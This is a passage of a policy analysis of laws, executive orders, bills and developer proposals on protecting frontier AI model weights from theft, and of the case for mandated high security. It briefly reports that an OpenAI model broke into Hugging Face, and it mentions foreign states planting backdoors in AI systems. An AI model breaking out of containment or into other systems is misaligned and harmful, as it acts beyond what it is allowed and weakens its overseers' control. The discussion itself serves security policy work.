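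The code does not specify whether the security goal must include foreign states. If "expected" covers them, every signatory would be in breach under a strict reading, since by Anthropic's account no frontier developer can yet stop the most capable states. The Commission will presumably accept less. It has a stronger basis for questioning a goal that leaves out many insiders, as Anthropic's ASL-3 does, because insiders are explicitly mentioned in the code.

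The code also requires signatories to report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, to the Commission's AI Office, generally within five days of learning of it. This requirement applies even if no one has yet used the stolen model to cause harm.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. No fine for poorly protected weights seems to have become public by early December 2026, but four months is a short time for a first case.

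The act applies to providers, including American ones, that place models on the EU market. It may not cover a model that an American developer uses only internally.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". That covers both insiders and foreign spies, but the law sets no minimum level of protection, and this provision doesn't mention algorithmic secrets.

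The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, wrote that the bill would formalize what many frontier developers already did. Those commitments are now enforceable, but a developer can limit its risk of penalties by committing to little. Developers can also redact their published frameworks to protect their security or trade secrets.

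SB 53 counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign government could copy a model and use it secretly for years, and unless someone was killed or injured, the developer would have no duty under this provision to tell California.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to describe protections against unauthorized access, including by sophisticated attackers. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's law. The amended act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and fines for a first violation reach $1 million, according to the trade publication The Paypers.

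Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit should make it harder for a developer to publish a framework and ignore it. But if auditors check only whether a developer follows its own framework, they could pass a developer that never planned to defend against attacks by a nation-state.

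### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Its statement of policy includes protecting American intellectual property from "theft by adversaries", but none of its operative sections requires developers to protect their model weights.

The order mainly addresses models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It has agencies develop a classified process for measuring this ability, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. That access is subject to "appropriate" safeguards for cybersecurity and insider risk, but these apply only to the arrangement with the government and don't require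 developers to change their own systems.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing models. This limits what agencies can do under the order, but it doesn't prevent Congress from passing a licensing law. A rule on how to store weights would also not necessarily be a license.

Two analyses identify risks in the voluntary design. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the design leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, and that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems creates a new target for attackers. The law firm Ropes & Gray thinks that voluntary terms could become expectations that companies feel obliged to meet. It adds that developers may not know in advance whether their models will be covered, because the benchmark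 is classified.

The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. This shows that officials can get a model withdrawn without a licensing law, but the suspension doesn't give developers a standing duty to guard their models' weights.

Other federal measures are more relevant to theft. NSPM-11 offers security help to willing companies, Section 6601 calls for NSA guidance, and Section 1513 will bind developers that sell AI to the Defense Department.

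### The rescinded diffusion rule

The Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 was mainly about exports of advanced chips, but it also controlled exports of unpublished weights from models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies storing controlled weights abroad would have had to meet conditions on cybersecurity, buildings and staff. These conditions drew on FedRAMP High, the controls that the US government requires for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data.

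FedRAMP High is based on NIST's high baseline, which leaves out insider threats, so the conditions on staff would have mattered a good deal. Because the rule covered exports, it also left a developer that kept its weights in the United States largely free to choose how to protect them.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule. The rule therefore provides no evidence of whether such conditions work.

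### What developers have proposed

In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that it was time to go beyond transparency laws such as SB 53. He called for mandatory outside testing of powerful models. He also called for developers to protect their weights with strong security standards, test their own defenses, and work with the government against "major threat actors".

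Anthropic published a more specific framework under the same title. It names well-resourced state actors among those who might attack weights and training infrastructure. Developers would have to secure their whole development environment, presumably including many algorithmic secrets, against threats from inside and outside the company. They would publish an outline of their security program and give a government agency the details on request.

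This addresses the conflict between secrecy and accountability better than the state laws do, because an official could read what the public can't. But the framework's security clause doesn't set a required security level, so if a developer described SL2 protection in detail, the clause would give the agency no fixed standard for rejecting it.

Amodei's next outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Protecting weights is not one of the five, though a risk assessment or an audit could include it.

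Between the two essays, in October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, called the bill a translation of the June framework into legislative language. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) is otherwise hostile, but it describes the security provisions as among the draft's better parts.

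The bill was weak on enforcement. The evaluators who assess companies for catastrophic risk could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle. The court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators.

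That test is poorly suited to theft. A model can be quite safe to release through an API, with the developer watching for misuse, and still be dangerous if a foreign government steals it. The harm might also come years after the theft, which would make it hard to call imminent.

The draft would also have preempted SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, meaning federal law would override them. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Anthropic would rewrite part of the draft after the criticism.

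OpenAI proposed a different route in June. Its blueprint would write the three state laws into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Every large American developer would have to disclose its security practices, but each would still choose its own level of protection unless Congress added a requirement.

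### Bills in Congress

The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, 2026. It grew out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its sponsors' summary lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). None of these sets a required security level for model weights. Hashim considers the bill stronger overall than Anthropic's draft but considers the draft's security provisions better. The bill would also preempt the state laws.

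After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for the FRONTIER Act to include language on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Containment rules could also make model weights harder to steal, depending on their wording.

The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), a Senate bill, focuses much more on foreign states. It defines threat information to include foreign attempts to break into AI companies, copy their models' abilities or sabotage their supply chains. Its program for sharing this information would last at least three years, but it would cover only companies that serve a federal agency, and the sharing arrangements could not set standards or requirements. A new board at NIST would recommend security measures and ways to assess risks from employees,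 but companies would not have to adopt them.

The bill would impose one firm duty on developers, which is to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before releasing it. If a developer did this by handing over a copy, a spy would have one more place to steal the weights from. The bill calls for testing in a "secure environment" but doesn't define the term.

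The fine starts at $100,000 a day, which a frontier developer could easily afford. It applies for each day a model is available without the developer having "obtained" the NSA's voluntary security guidance. The wording is odd because, read literally, it requires the developer to obtain the guidance but not to follow it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a June text from the House science committee, would set up a center at NIST to study threats such as model extraction and tampering. The center would also help develop voluntary standards for data center and hardware security. It would get $20 million a year and have no regulatory power. No federal, state or local government could use information a company gave the center, including an admission of weak security, to regulate that company's related activities.

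Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that American AI legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, but that Democrats were due to take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. A Democratic bill could still meet resistance from the White House.

### Binding force and attackers compared

The table rates binding force on four levels. "None" means no security duty, "voluntary" means a company can decline, "disclosure" means it must publish a plan and answer for it, and "protection" means it must secure the model. Ratings for proposals assume Congress passes them as written. The last column shows the named attackers, ranging from none, through insiders and criminals, to states.

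| Instrument | Status, December 2026 | Binding force | Attacker addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Protection, at an "adequate" level | None named |
| EU Code of Practice | Open to signatories | Voluntary, but helps show compliance with Article 55 | Insiders and non-state attackers; states if "expected" |
| California SB 53 | In force | Disclosure | Insiders and outsiders of any kind |
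| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Disclosure | Much as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | Disclosure, with audits from 2028 | No class known to be named |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Voluntary | States, in its statement of policy only |
| AI diffusion rule | Rescinded | Protection, for controlled weights stored abroad | Foreign adversaries in general; no class set |
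| Anthropic's June framework | Proposal | Protection, with no level set | Insiders and states |
| Amodei's November outline | Proposal | None among the five principles | None named |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Under revision | Probably protection | Probably as in the June framework |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Proposal | Disclosure | As in the state laws |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending | Disclosure, with audits | None named in the sponsors' summary |
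| Warner's bill | Pending | Voluntary, apart from NSA access before release | States |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Draft | Voluntary | Types of attack, with no class of attacker |

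## The case for and against compulsory protection from states

No law in force requires a frontier developer to reach a particular security level. The argument for requiring one has four premises:

1. The theft of a frontier model can harm many people outside the company that built it.
2. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore spend too little on preventing theft.
3. A company that slows its research to improve security, while its competitors do not, loses ground to them.
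4. Secure buildings and chips take years, so work on them has to start before the need is obvious.

If all four are true, a rule that binds every developer could achieve what none of them would do alone.

### Why companies may spend too little

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in an American company's AI system for use in a future war. The backdoor does not reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to look for it. Economists call a cost like this, which falls on outsiders, an externality.

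The same reasoning applies to theft. Suppose a theft would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion, and a $1 billion security program would cut the chance of a theft by 10 percentage points. The program would save the company $500 million on average, so the company would turn it down. It would save society as a whole $5 billion, five times its cost. These numbers are invented, and the argument is weaker for a model that a thief could do little harm with.

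Companies have some reason to prevent theft, since a foreign competitor could use a stolen model to take their customers. But Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a company may face no consequences if the public never learns of a theft.

The third premise depends on how much security slows research. Brundage thinks a slowdown of 50 percent would be untenable for a single company, because none is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. If a developer is *L* months ahead and security slows it by a fraction *s*, its lead lasts

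L/s months

as long as its competitors keep their old pace. A four-month lead would disappear in eight months with a 50 percent slowdown, but would last more than three years with a 10 percent slowdown. A company could therefore adopt fairly light measures alone, but probably not everything in SL5.

Anthropic gave a similar reason for weakening its commitments in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the reason as a collective action problem. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks developers' safety plans, expects companies to abandon plans for strong security because of the cost, and notes that all their safety policies allow this.

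*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes one of the clearer proposals for compulsory protection. Developers would first tell the government how they protect their weights, and the requirements would become stricter as models became more capable. A company that refused to comply could not accumulate the chips it needs for a frontier training run, which would be a much harder threat to ignore than the fines in current laws.

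### What the fourth premise supports

Nevo proposes a national sprint toward SL5, led by the White House over two to three years. It would cover hardware, software, staff, buildings and shared services, including quarterly test attacks on important AI systems by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA. The government would first build small prototype data centers that can run models but not train them from scratch. These could also house a model in an emergency if it turned out, after training, to need protection. The government would own the full-scale facilities that followed and run them with private partners, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

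Nevo wants what the essay calls optionality, the ability to raise security quickly if it becomes necessary. Nevo leaves open whether the government should later require developers to use the new protections, pay them to, or let them choose. Long construction times are therefore a good argument for starting work now, but not for making every developer operate at SL5 now. A government could compel developers to prepare, or pay for that work.

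### Slower research, including safety research

Dan Braun of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argues in *Implications of the AI security gap* that people in the field badly underestimate how much strict security would slow them down. Researchers would have to wait for approval before running experiments or using new tools, would have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with, and could not freely use the newest models as assistants.

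Braun thinks safety research may suffer more than other work. Much of it involves testing the most capable model available in many ways, which requires wide access to the model that a security team most wants to lock away. Studies of a model's internal workings can also produce large amounts of data that reveal something about the weights, so an output limit would block such studies. A rule meant to reduce the danger from AI could therefore delay the discovery that a model is dangerous for some other reason.

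Some strict measures might even weaken security. RAND's SL5 benchmark restricts software to in-house or extremely reliable sources, but Braun points out that when few people use a tool, fewer of its flaws are found. A developer that replaced popular software with its own versions might leave more undiscovered flaws for a patient attacker to exploit.

Braun still considers the burdens justified for technology that could cause extreme harm. Brundage would reduce them by focusing on protecting weights, which few researchers need to read directly, and no longer trying to protect most algorithmic secrets. That would spare researchers most of the compartmentalization, but a foreign state with plenty of chips could then steal the methods and train its own models.

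Neither author measures the slowdown. The results of Anthropic's trials of isolated environments could tell a regulator more than any amount of argument.

### Objections to the rules themselves

A detailed rule may be out of date before it takes effect, as the slow pace of electric grid standards suggests. A regulator could instead require a result, such as surviving a test attack of a given size, but the regulator would need testers able to imitate a state attacker.

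Another weakness of rules that depend on a model's abilities is that they can give developers a reason not to declare that a model has reached a threshold. GovAI reports that Anthropic's old policy did this, because a declaration would trigger very costly measures or even a pause. A law with the same kind of threshold would do the same unless someone other than the developer did the testing.

Compulsory security could also favor the largest companies. A security program costing $500 million a year would be a little over 1 percent of a $40 billion computing budget, roughly Anthropic's annualized computing spending in the third quarter of 2026, but 25 percent of a $2 billion budget. Belfield expects the burden to fall only on the very largest companies, because nobody else could afford frontier training. If smaller companies do get close to the frontier, a strict rule could keep them out. Shared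 tools would help them, and Brundage suggests public funding for open-source designs that let staff use a model without letting them copy it.

Vetting foreign researchers is a harder problem. Brundage thinks it would be unworkable to require security clearances for everyone at a frontier developer, because so many important staff are not citizens. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which calls for protection good enough to stop states, lists staff with international ties among its open research questions. A regulator could limit the strictest vetting to the custodians of the weights, as with defense clearances, but that would do little to protect algorithmic secrets.

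Closer government involvement could let officials favor companies that please them. If the only approved place to train a frontier model is a government-owned facility, officials decide who can train one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also asks whether security could be harmful because it stops other countries from seeing what a developer is doing. A government that cannot see a rival's work may assume the worst and rush its own development.

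The forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* describes a related danger. Winning a race to build advanced AI is worth less if a loser can steal the winner's model, so good security could give developers more reason to race. The post does not claim that this is likely. Security could also have the opposite effect, since a developer with a safe lead can give up some of it to be more cautious.

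### Whether the weights are worth guarding

Open-weight models are the strongest reason to doubt that SL5 is worth its cost. If anyone can soon download an equally good model, stealing a protected one puts the thief only a few months ahead.

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of each leading open-weight model. Epoch AI made a similar comparison of general ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

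| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability on December 3, 2026 | 93 days for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro; 177 for the best American one, Amazon Ergo |
| Epoch AI | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking, with GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Barry | Hacking, with GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

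The gap in hacking ability is the most relevant to national security, and it seems to be larger than the general gap. AISI describes it as time for defenders to prepare before anyone can use the same abilities without safeguards. Defenders would lose that time if a state stole a model on its release day. AISI warns that its figures cannot be used to predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability it saw in April 2026.

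These comparisons use publicly available models, and Raschka notes that developers may have had equally good private models earlier. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that the real risk is the theft of unreleased models, partly because they could speed up a rival's own research. A state that kept stealing them undetected could stay several months ahead of anything it could download.

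Distillation also reduces the need to steal a model's weights. Brundage replies that distilled copies have performed worse than the originals, and that in some cases an attacker needs the actual weights. If distillation is one reason the gap between open-weight and closed models is small, that gap might grow once developers get better at preventing distillation.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) raises a different doubt. If future models owe most of their ability to heavy computing each time someone uses them, a thief avoids the cost of training but must still pay the larger cost of running the model. The paper's example assumes that training stays near GPT-4's scale, which has not happened, but the cost of running a stolen model still matters for a state that is short of chips.

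The case for SL5 is weak for a model that open-weight developers will match in three months, but strong if the model could do great harm in that time. A single rule for every frontier model would impose the same requirement in both cases.

### What only a government can supply

Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. They think SL5 would take at least five years and active help from national security agencies. That would be mid-2031 at the earliest, two or three years after the SL5 Task Force's target date.

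The five-year estimate deserves less weight than the paper's rankings. The researchers interviewed senior experts, held a workshop where 14 participants scored the priorities, and had seven more experts judge how difficult each would be. But individual authors then wrote the chapters from their own knowledge, so the estimate is not a survey result. Nevo is a senior author of the paper, so it is not independent support for Nevo's essay.

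The authors' commercial interests also matter here. Three of them work for Irregular, a testing company that helped design the interviews and the workshop, and two of those three co-founded the company and own part of it. According to the disclosure statement, Irregular could gain business from some of the recommendations, including public-private partnerships and wider security standards. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents, but that interest mainly concerns a different chapter.

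Gekker and colleagues say that private companies cannot independently provide the isolation SL5 needs. That seems too strong, because the SL5 draft describes isolated networks and shielded rooms that companies could build themselves. Some things do require a state's authority, though:

| Mostly money and time | State authority |
|---|---|
| Isolated networks, encryption devices and output limits | Intelligence on which foreign services are targeting whom |
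| Shielded buildings and private guards | Counterintelligence operations against foreign spies |
| Chips with better isolation, if chipmakers cooperate | Release of classified technology against tampering and emissions |
| Interviews and ordinary background checks | Government records for vetting, and changes to employment law |
| Commercial break-in tests | Tests with secret software flaws and a state's other methods |
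| Spare capacity for safety research | Sanctions and diplomacy against thieves |

A developer that spends billions of dollars a quarter can afford much of what is listed in the left column. Nevo's figure of tens of billions presumably includes data centers that developers need anyway, so the extra cost of security could be much smaller.

The right column supports government help, which need not be compulsory, since agencies can offer intelligence and testing to willing companies. If SL5 depends on the government, it would also be unfair to punish a developer for missing it when the agencies had not done their part. A workable rule would therefore give the government duties too.

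### Alternatives to a mandate

A government could subsidize the protection that companies do not find profitable. In the earlier example, it would have to cover at least $500 million of the $1 billion program. Gekker and colleagues suggest tax incentives, direct funding and purchases tied to a verified security level. Brundage favors government funding for chips that keep data encrypted during use, because every developer would benefit and none would capture the full return. Subsidies compensate less well for lost research time, so a developer that fears falling behind may refuse one that covers only its guards and buildings.

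Holding developers liable for the harm after a theft would, in theory, correct the externality without officials having to choose a security level. In practice, the victim of a foreign cyberattack would have to show that the attackers used a stolen model and that the developer had protected it badly. If only one theft in five came to light, a developer facing $45 billion in claims would pay $9 billion on average, and the threat of claims might discourage it from looking for thefts. Gekker and colleagues mention legal protection for companies with verified good security. That could encourage investment, but someone would have to define good security, which liability was meant to make unnecessary.

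Under a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage, the government would keep a detailed, mostly classified plan for responses such as sanctions, and publish a vaguer warning. The experts in the same study ranked this strategy first in importance, but not among their ten most cost-effective priorities. It is also not among the recommendations listed in Irregular's disclosure.

A threat deters a thief only if

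qC > V

where *V* is the value of the stolen model to the thief, *C* is the cost of the punishment, and *q* is the chance that the victim's government detects the theft, identifies the thief and responds. If *q* is 20 percent, the punishment has to cost more than five times what the model is worth. Better monitoring at developers would raise *q*, so deterrence depends partly on the security it might seem to replace. Gekker and colleagues add that the United States usually identifies the source of major cyber operations but has more trouble proving it in public, and that naming AI models as strategic assets could attract attackers.

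Developers could build what they need for SL5 and switch it on only when a model justified it. Thiergart described this option as the task force's mission, and the draft standard allows six months for the switch. But a stolen model might stay ahead of open-weight models on hacking for only about that long. The developer would therefore have to decide well before it finished training, when it knew least about what the model could do. It would also still face competitors, so it might never decide to switch. A law could require developers to be ready and let an official or an agreed test trigger the switch. This would cost much less than requiring permanent SL5, but it wouldn't protect anything a spy had taken before the switch.

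The Cipher Brief's article proposes softer measures, including voluntary guidelines, an industry center for sharing threat information, and designating AI a critical infrastructure sector supported by one federal agency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that coordinated effort could bring some improvements fairly quickly, but closing the gaps would take substantial investment. Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, is more optimistic than most and calls the problem "quite solvable" in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*.

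### Evidence that could settle the disputes

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much power officials should have over AI, but most are about facts that can be checked. For example, a drill would show how long the switch to SL5 takes, and AISI can repeat its tests with each new open-weight model. Evidence about theft is harder to get, and a theft may already have happened undetected while a government waits for proof.

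| Premise behind a mandate | Would support it | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies spend too little | Developers reject measures that cost far less than the public harm they would prevent | Several developers reach SL4 voluntarily, and outside testers confirm it |
| Research can bear the cost | Teams in isolated environments lose about a tenth of their output | They lose nearly half, or safety teams cannot run important experiments |
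| A stolen model is worth having | A state uses one for attacks that no downloadable model could carry out | Open-weight models match each new hacking ability within weeks |
| Companies cannot reach SL5 alone | Government testers keep getting into a privately built SL5 site by routes the company could not close | The site holds up against repeated attacks by those testers |
| Voluntary readiness is not enough | Developers fail a drill, or pass it and then leave a dangerous model outside | They move such a model into SL5 before it finishes training, without an order |
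| A rule can keep up with the technology | A regulator updates its tests within months of a new kind of attack | Developers spend their time meeting requirements that no longer stop anyone |
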